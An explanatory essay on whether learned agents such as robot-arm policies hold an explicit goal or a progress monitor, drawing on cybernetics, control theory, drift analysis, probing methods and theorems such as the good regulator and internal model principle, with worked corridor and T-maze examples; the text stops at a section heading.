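# Whether learned agents track progress towards a goal without representing the goal

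## What the question is, and the terms it needs

A learned agent is a program whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules, such as a neural network that drives a robot arm, plays a game or operates a computer. Many such agents can carry out tasks that take dozens of steps and recover from disturbances along the way. Biologists, engineers and philosophers have long disagreed about whether this requires an internal representation of the goal, an internal check on progress towards it, or neither. The disagreement has become easier to test in neural networks, because experimenters can read and overwrite the numbers inside a network while it runs.

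### One push, four designs

Suppose a robot arm has learned to pick up a block and drop it in a tray. When the arm is halfway to the tray, someone pushes it well off its path. The arm swings back, perhaps along a route that never appeared in training, and drops the block in the tray. At least four designs would produce this behavior.

The simplest way for a controller to recover when its arm is pushed off course is to have a fixed reaction to each observation. After the push, the camera delivers a new image, and the controller makes the movement it has for that image. It keeps no record of the old path, so it has no path to restore. *System and agents*, a University of Oxford course page on agent designs, gives the example of a vacuum-cleaning robot that ends up cleaning the room although nothing in its program represents a clean room. Its designers had the goal in mind and chose reactions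 that lead to it.

Another arm reacts to its current input but also uses memory. If the gripper hides the block from the camera, a full gripper and an empty one look alike, so the controller needs some record of whether the fingers closed on anything a few seconds ago. That record is about the past and need not include anything about the tray.

The controller may instead have a goal state, an internal state that specifies "the left-hand tray" separately from the current camera image. If we replace that state with one for the right-hand tray, the same arm, facing the same scene, goes right. After the push, this controller works out its next movement from the new position and the unchanged goal.

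The most elaborate arm has a goal state and a monitor. The monitor is a process that compares the present state with the goal, or with the progress expected by that point, and triggers a correction, a change of plan or a stop. For example, if the block is further from the tray after six seconds than expected, the monitor switches the arm from carrying to recovering.

Someone watching the arm could not tell which kind it was. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, a research post written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguishes two senses of "goal-directed". An agent is goal-directed behaviourally if describing it by a goal helps to predict what it does, and mechanistically if such a description helps to predict its internal structure. The post's example is a maze-solver, which might use a good set of heuristics or might run a depth-first search, following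 each path to its end before backing up. A commenter objected that these two solvers would behave alike only in the mazes someone has tried. That seems right, and it makes the question easier to answer than it first looks, because moving the tray, hiding it or offering two of them may reveal differences between arms that respond alike to a push. It is less clear how far such tests can go. The post only conjectures that an agent which behaves in a goal-directed way, given complicated enough goals and diverse enough environments, will also have a goal and an optimising process inside.

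### Policies, loops and anticipation

All four controllers are policies. A policy is a learned mapping from what an agent observes, and may remember, to its next action. All four also run in a closed loop, so each action depends on a fresh observation of the results so far. In an open loop, the designer or the controller fixes the actions in advance. An arm that replayed a recorded motion would open its gripper over the floor after the push. Recovery from a push therefore rules out an open loop but little else.

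The idea that feedback might account for purpose goes back to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces that essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to extrapolate from tracking data to where an aircraft would be when the shell arrived. The device failed, but the essay became central to cybernetics, the study of control in machines and organisms.

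Rosenblueth and colleagues called behaviour purposeful if one may interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation in time or space to some other object or event. They conceded that "may interpret" is vague. Some purposeful behaviour uses feedback, which they defined as control by the margin of error between the object's position and the goal. A snake striking at a frog acts purposefully but without feedback in this sense, because the strike is probably too quick for any signal from the eye to alter it once it has begun. A target-seeking torpedo uses feedback to correct its course all the way to the target.

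They then divided feedback by whether it extrapolates. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, but there is no sign that it predicts the path of a moving source. A cat starting after a running mouse heads for where the mouse is going to be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes what they called second-order prediction, because the thrower has to predict both the target's path and the stone's.

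Anticipatory feedback, then, is feedback that acts on a predicted state or consequence and not only on the error already observed. It can be very cheap. Write e(t) for the error at time t and e′(t) for its rate of change. A controller that responds to

e(t) + T · e′(t)

is responding, to a first approximation, to the error T seconds from now. It needs a speed sensor, or a memory of the last reading, and it needs no simulation of the world. The gain is practical. Rosenblueth and colleagues pointed out that feedback with too little damping overshoots in ever larger swings, and compared this to a patient with cerebellar disease whose hand shakes more and more as a glass of water nears the mouth. Acting on where the error is heading is a standard way to damp such swings.

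They classified behaviour by the relation of output to input and deliberately left out internal organisation. The term "predictive" therefore describes how the cat runs. It leaves open whether any separate state in the cat's brain stands for the mouse's future position, and whether one stands for the goal.

### What counts as an explicit goal

An explicit goal representation is an internal state that specifies the target separately from the current situation, can change while the situation stays the same, and redirects behaviour to the new target when it changes. A goal is implicit when behaviour reliably reaches an end but no separate internal state specifies that end.

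A car's cruise control meets every criterion for having an explicit goal. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* describes the device by adapting a diagram of Wiener's. A speedometer measures the actual speed, a comparator takes the difference between that and a signal that stands for the desired speed, and this error drives the correction. The driver can change the desired speed while the actual speed is still the same, and the car then speeds up or slows down. The comparator also serves as a rudimentary monitor. So even a simple device can have an explicit goal, and having one is separate from anticipating. A plain cruise control has an explicit goal but predicts nothing. A machine that chases a moving lamp by extrapolating the lamp's path does predict, but it may hold no state for its target beyond what its light sensor delivers.

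The lamp-chaser shows the difference between perceiving a goal object and representing it as a goal, which are easy to confuse in neural networks. While a network processes an input, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. (In a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, researchers often study the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to.) Researchers study what activations encode by training a probe, a small model that predicts a chosen quantity from them. Suppose a probe recovers the tray's position from the arm's activations. This shows that the network perceives the tray, but an arm that reaches the tray by sight has to encode its position anyway, as it does the edge of the table. To show that the network represents the tray as a goal, an experimenter would put two trays in view, hold the image fixed, and find an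 internal state that differs according to which tray the arm is going to and that redirects the arm when changed.

The ethologist David McFarland made a related division in 1989 between three kinds of system. A goal-achieving system registers its arrival at the goal, or at least behaves differently once there, but how it gets there depends largely on its surroundings. A goal-seeking system tends towards the goal because of how it is built, without representing the goal, as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl. A goal-directed system is the only one of the three in which a representation of the goal helps to guide behaviour. On this division the purely reacting arm is goal-seeking, and the two arms with a goal state are goal-directed. In *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals* (1989), a debate between three scientists and three philosophers, McFarland took an extreme position and questioned whether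 the scientific study of animal behaviour needs the concept of goal-directed behaviour at all.

Stopping at the right moment is also weak evidence for a goal state. *Mistakes in action*, a philosophical paper about survival goals such as feeding the body's tissues, argues that markers for goals, rather than the goals themselves, start and stop goal-directed actions. For example, a meal ends long before the food nourishes those tissues. A robot arm could likewise release its block in response to a cue, such as the rim of a tray filling the camera image, without comparing anything with a stored target.

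### Where people have stood

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued against internal models in 1991 on the grounds that the world can serve as its own model. A robot that can look again has little use for a stored description of what it would see. Keijzer (1998), in *Doing Without Representations Which Specify What To Do*, places Brooks among the "interactionists", who explain behaviour by the interplay of nervous system, body and environment. Keijzer was sympathetic to this approach, but noted that it had worked only for comparatively simple behaviour, and only when the environment supplied enough context for the right response. He thought the real challenge was "anticipatory behaviour", which is organised over long periods and for which the immediate surroundings give too little guidance. He meant this to be broader than anticipatory feedback. He thought an extended interactionist account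 could also explain such behaviour without an internal specification of future goal states, but he offered only a conceptual outline. For the arm, much may depend on whether the tray is in plain view or behind a screen.

Researchers who train agents on many goals at once instead use a goal-conditioned policy, which receives the goal as an input alongside the observation. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, define a goal as a pair, g = (z, R), where z is a compact code for the target and R is a function that measures achievement of it. For the arm, z might be the coordinates of a tray and R a score for how near the block is to them. The policy learns from the reward that R supplies, but once trained it needs only z and the observation to act, so it may pursue a target without containing anything that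 checks its progress. A policy could also ignore z even though it receives it, in which case it would fail the last of the three conditions.

Most agents get no such input, and the question was unsettled for them when *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) addressed it. The paper defines a policy as planning towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. This definition requires both prediction and a goal. The paper's clear example is PlaNet, which has separate learned models of the current state, of how states change, and of reward. PlaNet generates many candidate sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, adds up the predicted reward and refines its candidates accordingly. If the reward model has learned robust representations of desirable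 outcomes, those are PlaNet's goals. A model-free policy, a single network trained with no separate model of its environment, has no parts designated for these functions. Ngo and colleagues called the extent to which such policies implicitly plan towards internal goals "an important open question", but cited evidence that the necessary ingredients can arise in training.

Meeden (1994), in *Towards Planning*, trained small networks to make a robot seek or avoid a light, and varied whether the network received its goal constantly, for one step, or only implicitly. In one of the implicit versions, on a physical robot, a unit inside the network came to behave like a goal signal. Something goal-like can therefore form inside a network even when the goal is withheld from its input, although the unit's resemblance to a goal signal does not show that it functioned as a goal.

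### Four claims about progress

The same gap between resemblance and use opens up for progress. A progress measure is any quantity that changes steadily as the goal comes nearer, such as the expected number of steps left; the formulas come with the discussion of closed loops. Writers often pass from one of the following claims to another as if they were the same:

1. Behaviour makes progress: the measure improves as the agent acts.
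2. Progress is weakly decodable: a probe can read the measure from the activations, on inputs like those it was trained on.
3. Progress is strongly decodable: the same probe stays right when an experimenter deliberately changes the inputs that determine progress.
4. Progress is steerable: writing a new value of the measure into the activations changes behaviour as a real change in progress would.

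Suppose the arm always takes forty steps when nobody interferes. A probe trained on undisturbed runs could predict the steps left almost perfectly from activations that only track elapsed time. After a push, the arm has further to go, but those activations don't reflect the delay, so the probe gives the wrong answer. In that case progress was only weakly decodable. If the probe's estimate instead rises with the push, the activations carry something that follows the actual situation. Even then, the network might not use it. The probe could be relying on the distance from gripper to tray, which gives a fair estimate of the steps left and is bound to be encoded in the activations in some form. Only intervention can show whether the network uses the quantity. If an experimenter writes "one step left" into the activations in mid-air and the gripper opens, the quantity plays a part in control.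 Activation patching, a related method, copies activations from one run of a network into another to see what changes in its output.

Steerable progress would not be enough to establish an explicit goal, because a state that means "one step left" does not specify which tray is the goal. It would not establish a monitor either, unless the network compared the progress quantity with something and changed its behavior based on the result.

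An agent that relies on fixed reactions will probably fail where training gave it no suitable reaction, whereas an agent with an explicit goal may pursue that goal competently in new conditions, even if the goal is wrong. Ngo and colleagues describe a toy environment in which agents were trained where boxes outnumbered keys. When keys outnumbered boxes, the agents kept collecting keys even though most had become useless. To predict what those agents would do in another environment, we would need to know whether a stored goal or a habit of going to keys was driving them.

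## What a closed loop can achieve with no goal inside it

An agent can make substantial progress towards a goal by habit, without storing the goal. For example, suppose an agent is in a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, with the goal at cell 4. Its only policy is "move right". Each move succeeds with probability 0.8. Otherwise the agent slips one cell to the left, or stays put if it is in cell 0. The run ends when it reaches cell 4. This policy has no goal state, monitor or memory, yet the agent makes progress that is easy to calculate.

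Let h(s) be the expected number of steps left from cell s, with h = 0 at the goal. From any other cell, the agent takes one step and then has the expected number of steps left from wherever it lands:

h(s) = 1 + Σ P(s′|s) · h(s′)

Here P(s′|s) is the probability that a step from s ends in s′, and the sum is over all cells. For cell 3, the equation is h(3) = 1 + 0.8 · 0 + 0.2 · h(2). Solving the equations for the four cells together gives h of about 6.11, 4.86, 3.30 and 1.66 for cells 0 to 3.

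The sum in the equation is the average value of h after the step, and it equals h(s) − 1, so h falls by exactly 1 per step on average. From cell 2, for example, a successful move leaves an expected 1.66 steps and a slip leaves 4.86. The average is 0.8 × 1.66 + 0.2 × 4.86 = 2.30, which is 1 less than the 3.30 expected from cell 2. This holds for any policy that reaches the goal in finite expected time, whether or not the policy is sensible.

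No variable inside the agent tracks h, because the policy gives the same instruction in every cell. Progress in this example is a property of the agent and the corridor together, so h can change even when the agent does not. If the floor gets more slippery and moves succeed with probability 0.6, h(0) rises from 6.11 to about 11.98.

The closed loop also reaches the goal more reliably than a short list of moves. Four "right" commands sent open loop from cell 0 reach the goal only if all four succeed, which has probability 0.8⁴, or 0.41. The closed loop keeps going and always arrives eventually. He, He and Yao (2013) prove in *A Unified Markov Chain Approach to Analysing Randomised Search Heuristics* that, when the number of states is finite and the rules stay fixed, the probability of having arrived tends to 1 if and only if the goal is reachable from every state. In the corridor, four successes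 in a row are enough from any cell, so the chance of not having arrived after 20 steps is below 0.59⁵, or about 7%.

Feedback matters little in this corridor because it only determines when the agent stops. Ten "right" commands issued without feedback would get the agent to the goal with probability 0.93, provided it stayed in the goal cell once it arrived. Feedback matters much more if a slip can carry the agent past the goal, because the correct direction then depends on where the agent is, and no fixed list of moves works for every run.

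### Why a falling measure says little about the goal

Now suppose someone moves the goal to cell 0, and the agent goes on moving right. (In cell 4, a successful move now leaves it against the end wall.) It will still reach cell 0 eventually, through an unlucky run of slips. The same equation gives the expected number of steps:

| Cell | Steps left, goal at cell 4 | Steps left, goal at cell 0 |
|---|---|---|
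| 0 | 6.11 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.86 | 425 |
| 2 | 3.30 | 530 |
| 3 | 1.66 | 555 |
| 4 | 0 | 560 |

The new measure also falls by exactly 1 per step on average, even though the agent spends nearly all its time at the wrong end of the corridor. Such a measure exists for every state that the loop reaches in finite expected time, including states that nobody would call its goal. We therefore can't tell from such a measure what the agent's goal is, or whether it has one. We would learn more by comparing how quickly the agent and other policies reach the state, or by testing whether the agent's behaviour changes when the goal moves.

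Mathematicians who study search algorithms know this construction well. Lengler (2017), in *Drift Analysis*, explains that they estimate running times by choosing a measure of progress and calculating its average fall per step. If a non-negative quantity that is zero only at the goal falls on average by at least δ per step from every other state, the expected time to arrive is at most its starting value divided by δ. Lengler notes that a quantity with a constant average rate of fall exists whenever the expected time is finite. The expected number of steps left is one such quantity, since it falls by 1 per step on average "for rather trivial reasons", but writing it down requires already knowing the running time.

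Engineers similarly use a Lyapunov function to prove that a system will settle at a target. The function gives each state a number, which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and which falls along every path the system can take. The energy of a marble rolling in a bowl with friction is one example. When chance is involved, the number only has to fall on average, and Lengler notes that drift analysis is often called the "Lyapunov function method" in that setting. The expected number of steps left is a Lyapunov function in this looser sense. An engineer can use a Lyapunov function to prove that a controller works without building the function into the controller.

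More natural measures often fall unevenly. One of Lengler's examples is a collector who buys packets, each containing one of n equally common coupons, until the set is complete. When s kinds are missing, the next packet contains a missing kind with probability s/n. With ten kinds, the first packet always helps, the last missing kind takes ten packets on average, and the whole set takes about 29. The collector does the same thing each time and only has to notice when the set is complete. A measure may even stay level on average while the goal is close. Lengler describes a process in which a number either drops to zero or doubles, with equal probability. Its expected value never changes, yet it reaches zero in two steps on average.

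Comparing the present state with a standard does not guarantee success either. He and his colleagues give the example of a program that searches the whole numbers from 0 to 100 for the highest value of (x − 49)². It tries a neighbouring number and moves there only if the score improves. The best answer is 100, but a search that starts from 20 improves its score by going down, and it gets stuck at 0. None of 100,000 simulated runs found the best answer. The program's explicit comparison of scores led it from 80 away from the best answer to 100 away. A version that accepts a worse step half the time can reach 100 from any starting number, although it may take a very long time.

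### What anticipation adds

A controller often sees the results of its actions late. Suppose x is the error, and at each step the controller corrects a fraction k of the error it sees, which is d steps old:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k · x(t−d)

With no delay, each step multiplies the error by 1 − k, so the error shrinks to zero for any k between 0 and 2. A delay of one step lowers the upper limit to 1, and a delay of two steps lowers it to 0.618. *At Stability's Edge* (Giladi, Nacson and colleagues, 2019) derives the general limit for a delay of d steps, 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)). The paper is about training neural networks on many machines at once, where updates arrive late, but the equation is the same. The equation also appears in ecology. *Local stability implies global stability for the 2-dimensional Ricker map* (Bartha, Garab and Krisztin, 2012) models a population whose growth depends on its density.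 The limit for its equilibrium is 2 when growth depends on present density and 1 when it depends on density one generation earlier.

When k = 1.2 and there is no delay, an error of 1 shrinks to −0.2, then 0.04. If the controller's readings are one step late, a push that creates an error of 1 produces the errors 1, 1, −0.2, −1.4, −1.16, 0.52, 1.91. The swings grow because the controller's next reading still shows the old error after it has been corrected, so the controller corrects it again.

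A predictor prevents this by taking account of corrections already on their way. Let u(t) be the correction at time t, and suppose that each correction shifts the error by exactly its own size. The controller adds the corrections it has issued recently to the last error it saw:

predicted error = x(t−d) + u(t−d) + … + u(t−1)

The controller then corrects a fraction k of the predicted error. If nothing else has disturbed the system in the meantime, the prediction equals the present error, and the loop is again stable for k up to 2. In the example, the errors are now 1, 1, −0.2, 0.04. The controller still responds to the push one step late, but it no longer corrects the same error twice. Otto Smith devised a well-known controller on this principle in 1957.

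Unlike the plain loop, the predictor needs a forward model (a rule for what each action does to the state) and a memory of recent actions. It needs no additional goal state, since the target is still whatever makes the error sensor read zero. The delay gives an agent a practical reason to have a model, separate from the theorems meant to show that it must have one. But a wrong model can make the predictor less stable than the plain loop. If the real corrections have only half the effect the model assumes, the predictor with a one-step delay is stable only for k up to about 1.33. The plain loop with the same delay would be stable for k up to 2, because its corrections are weaker too.

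Robot policies have the same problem. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands, typically in chunks of several actions. *SmolVLA* (2025) points out that the robot usually carries out a whole chunk before it passes a new observation to the policy, so it acts open loop within each chunk. According to *React When You Need To* (2026), this also makes the robot stall between chunks. *SmolVLA* removes the stall by computing the next chunk while the robot is still carrying out the last one, but the new actions are then based on an old observation. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) defines the delay as the computing time divided by the length of a control step, rounded down. For example, a tenth of a second of computing at 50 steps per second gives a delay of five steps.

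*VLASH* (2025) deals with this much as the predictor does. It adds the queued movements to the robot's current state and gives the model the resulting future state alongside the latest camera image. Training pairs the same image with robot states from various later moments, which encourages the network to rely on the state. The forecast covers only the robot's own body, so it doesn't include where a rolling block will be. The goal still comes from the written instruction.

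Another method in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* adds a small correcting network. One of its inputs encodes how far the robot is through the current chunk. This input changes regularly with every step, but it tracks how long ago the actions were planned rather than progress towards the goal.

### Anticipation during training

An agent can also benefit from anticipation without predicting anything when it acts. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and reward. In the corridor, reward comes only at the end, so training needs a way to credit earlier good steps, such as the one from cell 1 to cell 2. A common solution, the actor-critic method, trains a second function alongside the policy. This value function, or critic, estimates how much reward is still to come from each state, with later reward counting for less. If arriving earns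 a reward of 1 and each step of waiting multiplies that by 0.9, then on a floor without slips the value under the best policy is 0.9 to the power of the distance to the end, which is 0.66, 0.73, 0.81, 0.90 and 1 for cells 0 to 4.

After each step, the training procedure compares 0.9 times the value of the new cell with the value of the old one. A move right from cell 2 gives 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81, which equals the value of cell 2, so the move was as good as expected. A move left gives 0.9 × 0.73 = 0.66, which is 0.15 lower, so training makes that move less likely in future. The critic learns by a similar comparison, shifting its estimate for each cell towards 0.9 times the value of the next, so high values spread backwards from the goal.

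After training, the engineer can discard the critic and keep only the policy, which moves right in cell 2 because moving right led to reward in the past. The critic evaluated the consequences of moves during training, so the policy does not have to, and it does not plan in Ngo and colleagues' sense. An agent that predicted the outcome of every move would walk down the corridor in the same way.

Some agents do need their values at run time. DQN, an early deep-learning player of Atari games, learns a value for each available action and picks the action with the highest one, so without the values it has no policy. Programs that search ahead through possible moves often use value estimates to judge the positions they reach. In many actor-critic systems, the policy and the critic share layers of one network, so the network that acts keeps whatever those layers learned from training the critic.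 If a researcher finds something like a value in such a network, it may be guiding the actions, or it may be left over from training.

### A paddle that follows the ball

According to perceptual control theory, which William Powers began to develop in the 1950s, organisms vary their actions to keep their perceptions close to reference values. *High Performance Across Two Atari Paddle Games* (Gulrez and Mansell, 2021) describes a game player built by hand on this principle, without training. It plays Breakout, where a ball bounces off a paddle and knocks bricks out of a wall, and Pong, a simple table tennis game. Ordinary image processing finds the ball and the paddle in each frame. The top level of the controller compares the distance between them with a reference value of zero. The difference, or error, sets the reference for the paddle's direction, and two further levels turn this into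 button presses. The designers set the gain, or strength of response, to 1 at every level.

The player's best scores were 862 in Breakout and 18 in Pong, where the maximum is 21. Gulrez and Mansell list 401 and 21 for DQN, and a human record of 864 in Breakout. Best scores overstate typical performance. Over 500 games, Gulrez and Mansell report an "average highest score" above 400 in Breakout and a usual winning margin of five or six points in Pong. The comparison also doesn't account for how much the designers contributed by choosing the distance to the ball as the thing to control.

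This controller does contain an explicit goal, which is to keep the paddle under the ball. The reference value is separate from the current distance, and changing it would make the paddle wait to one side of the ball. But the controller has no state for the bricks or the score, so clearing the wall is at most an implicit goal. The wall comes down because the paddle keeps returning the ball, and the ball breaks the bricks. Gulrez and Mansell mention that when only one or two bricks were left, the game tended to get stuck and the player usually lost a life. They did not test why, but it may be because no part of the controller aims the ball.

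### When the present view is not enough

The corridor policy and the paddle controller choose each move from their current observation, which works only if that observation is enough to determine the right move. A T-maze is the standard example of a task where it is not. At the start, the agent sees a light on the left or the right. It then goes down a corridor to a junction, where it must turn to the side the light was on. The junction looks the same on both kinds of trial, so a policy without memory must turn left with the same probability q on both. If the two kinds are equally common, the policy turns the correct way with probability ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½ whatever q is, so more training cannot improve it.

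One bit of memory solves the problem, but the bit doesn't have to be inside the agent. If the corridor is wide, the agent can move to the wall on the same side as the light and follow that wall to the junction, where it can tell which way to turn from its position. The policy is still memoryless, but the closed loop as a whole stores the bit. The argument about one half assumes that the view at the junction does not depend on what the agent did earlier, so it does not apply here. An experimenter could check for this strategy by moving the agent to the middle of the corridor before it reaches the junction, which would erase the bit.

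Fixed reactions also cope with some changes of goal. If a lamp marks the goal, a policy of moving towards the lamp keeps working when someone carries the lamp to the other end, because the agent can see the change. Fixed reactions can't adapt when the goal changes but the view stays the same. The agent that always moves right needs about 560 steps to get from cell 4 to cell 0, and nothing in its view indicates that it should move left. To adapt, an agent needs either an instruction in its input, as in a goal-conditioned policy, or an internal state that differs between goals. For example, a designer might add a switch between two simple policies, "always right" and "always left". Neither policy contains a goal, but the switch is an explicit goal representation, since flipping it redirects the agent while the view stays the same.

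Completion can also be invisible. Suppose a robot has to press a button exactly once and then leave, and the button gives no light, click or movement. The scene always looks the same, so a memoryless policy can only press with a fixed probability p at each step and leave otherwise. It presses exactly once with probability p(1 − p), which is at most one quarter. A single bit of memory, recording whether the robot has pressed the button, is again enough.

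The bits in the T-maze and at the button both begin as records of the past, but only the T-maze bit comes to represent a goal. If an experimenter flips the robot's bit, the robot presses the button a second time or leaves without pressing it, but the task it is built to carry out stays the same. This bit is a memory of what has been done, which a network that makes coffee also needs. If the experimenter flips the T-maze bit halfway down the corridor, the agent goes to the other arm. That bit began as a memory of a light but now specifies where the agent is going, so it counts as a memory of what is wanted, and as an explicit, if very small, goal representation.

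## When theory says an agent must contain a model or a goal

The T-maze argument proves that an agent needs memory for one particular task. According to several much broader theorems, any agent that controls its surroundings well enough must contain a model of them. A model describes how the world behaves, so even where such a theorem holds, it leaves open whether the agent must also contain a goal.

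### The good regulator theorem

The best known of these theorems comes from Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. Their setting has a system that produces events S (say, cold or mild weather), a regulator that answers each event with an action R (heating on or off), and an outcome Z that depends on both. The events occur with fixed probabilities. A regulator is optimal if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimising the entropy

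H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

This is zero when the outcome is always the same.

According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator responds to each event with one definite action, so R is a function of S. To prove this, suppose an optimal regulator sometimes turns the heating on and sometimes off in the same weather, with different outcomes. Shifting some probability from one action to the other, in whichever direction makes the outcome probabilities more unequal, would lower the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator can randomise only between actions that have the same outcome, and the simplest one keeps just one of those actions.

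Conant and Ashby called this function a model, and concluded that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment. But the function can be constant, so if leaving the heating off gives the same temperature whatever the weather, a regulator that always leaves it off counts as a model of the weather. They conceded that other regulators may do equally well without being models, and described these as "unnecessarily complex".

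The theorem implies even less about goals, because entropy measures how predictable the outcome is, not whether anyone wants it. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* repeats an example of a thermostat that counts as a good regulator because it reliably heats a room to 350°F.

Readers of that post also disputed whether the theorem covers feedback, since an ordinary thermostat senses the room (the outcome) and not the weather. Conant and Ashby thought it did, but they considered feedback inferior because it can correct an error only after one occurs. They preferred the example of a cow in a stream of ice-cold air. Its blood temperature rises without falling first, because its skin senses the cold and its body starts producing heat in advance. However, a fixed reflex from skin to muscle would be enough to produce this response.

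### The internal model principle

Francis and Wonham's internal model principle, from 1976, is more accurately named. Wonham (2018) states it informally in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* as the idea that a good controller incorporates a model of whatever generates the signals it has to track. The same applies to disturbances it has to cancel.

Take a car on cruise control that meets a hill. Let e be the speed error, u the correction and d the constant effect of the hill:

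e(t+1) = e(t) − u(t) + d

If the controller corrects a fraction k of the error, so that u = k · e, the car settles where the correction balances the hill, at an error of d/k. With d = 1 and k = 0.5, an error of 2 remains for as long as the hill lasts. Integral control removes it by adding a running total m of past errors:

u(t) = k · e(t) + m(t), with m(t+1) = m(t) + c · e(t)

The total keeps changing while there is any error, so the loop can settle only when e is zero, and m must then equal d. With k = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the loop does settle there.

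The running total is a model of the hill in the sense that, once the error is gone, both follow the same rule of staying constant. If the hill steepens so that d grows by 0.01 per step, m has to grow at the same rate, which requires a lasting error of 0.1. Removing this error requires a second running total, which lets m keep growing when the error is zero.

Wonham's general proof assumes that the system settles down, that regulation is then perfect, and that the outside world affects the controller only through the error. Once the error is zero, the controller runs on its own, but it must still produce the right corrections as the outside signal changes. Its internal states therefore have to change in step with the signal. The proof also assumes that the controller's states over time are enough to tell the outside states apart. An engineer who knew the hill in advance could instead build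 in a constant correction of 1, but that would work only on that hill. Wonham's second version therefore requires regulation to stay perfect while the properties of the system vary widely, and it shows that the controller then needs both feedback and an internal model.

The theorem's result depends largely on the assumption about telling states apart. *The Internal Model Principle*, an explanatory post, treats this assumption as a labelling rule under which outside states that never make a difference to the controller count as the same state. The controller is then guaranteed to copy only the distinctions that already affect it. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that this theorem and Conant and Ashby's both define "internal model" so loosely that systems which use no model qualify. He thinks a real model has to make predictions that represent variables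 in the target system and that the agent can use. The running total is a borderline case by this standard, since it comes to equal the effect of the hill and the controller uses it, but it predicts only that nothing will change.

m is not a goal, because if someone overwrites it, the car speeds up or slows down for a while and then returns to the speed the driver set. The principle assumes an error signal, which already depends on a desired speed, so it can't show that a goal is necessary.

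### Beliefs that an observer supplies

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) drops most of these assumptions by changing what it means to have a model. It treats the agent and its environment as two deterministic machines that exchange actions and sensor readings. An observer chooses a "good set", the combined states of agent and environment that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a "regulating set", a non-empty set of combined states that the pair never leaves once inside.

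The observer can then assign to each internal state of the agent the belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in the regulating set. In the T-maze, once the light is off, the regulating set might contain every situation in which the agent's bit matches the side the light was on and the agent has not entered the wrong arm. When the bit is set to "left", part of the assigned belief is that the light was on the left.

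Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when such beliefs update consistently with its actions and sensor readings, and always imply that the goal is currently met. The proof mostly restates the definition of a good regulator in terms of beliefs. Never leaving the regulating set is equivalent to the beliefs updating consistently, and the regulating set lies inside the good set exactly when every belief implies that the goal is met.

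This theorem applies to every good regulator, even a doorstop, which has a single internal state and can be interpreted as having a single belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. They do not yet have a measure of how trivial a model is.

The observer also chooses the goal, since it is just the good set. Here the T-maze bit counts as a belief about where the light was, but it is also an explicit goal representation. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either description.

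### Extracting a world model from a policy

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger result in *General agents contain world models*, because the model they recover must match the real environment. They assume an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the whole state and follows a deterministic goal-conditioned policy.

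A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several such sequences. A sub-goal might be to reach a certain state eventually or at the next step. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent has failure rate δ up to depth n if, for every goal no deeper than n, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable. For example, if the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.6, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it with probability at least 0.54.

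The proof is a procedure for questioning the agent. Suppose the corridor agent could also move left and accept goals, and we want to know the probability that a "right" command in cell 2 takes it to cell 3, which is in fact 0.8. We ask the agent to go to cell 2, issue the command, see where it lands and return, repeating this ten times. It may choose either the goal of landing in cell 3 at most r times or the goal of landing there more than r times.

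An optimal agent picks whichever option is more likely. When r = 7, "at most 7" has probability 0.32, so it picks "more than 7". When r = 8, "at most 8" has probability 0.62, so it switches. The median number of successes is therefore 8, which is possible only if the transition probability is between about 0.74 and 0.84. With 100 trials, the agent switches at r = 80, which narrows the range to between 0.794 and 0.804. An imperfect agent may choose wrongly when the two options are almost equally likely, which makes the switching point less clear.

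Writing P for the true probability of a transition, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered value is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 50, the error in the recovered probability can be about 0.11. Greater depth can make up for poor performance, so P can still be recovered to within 0.10 from an agent with δ = 0.9 that handles goals of depth 500. The relative error is larger for rare events. For P = 0.01, δ = 0.1 and n = 50, the error can be 0.02, which is twice the probability itself.

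At depth 1 the bound is infinite, and a second theorem shows that no better proof could give a useful one. The theorem concerns myopic agents, whose goals must be met immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent is optimal for every goal of this kind, its policy puts no useful limit on any transition probability. For instance, if the goal is to reach cell 3 from cell 2 in one step, the agent's policy must reflect that "right" is more likely to succeed than "left", but the policy would be the same whether "right" succeeded with probability 0.8 or 0.6.

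Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on varying amounts of random experience. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee covered none of them. The average error of the recovered model still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which the agent's average failure rate stayed within 0.04. The procedure may therefore work for agents that are competent only on average, though the test environment was very small.

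### What "contain" means here

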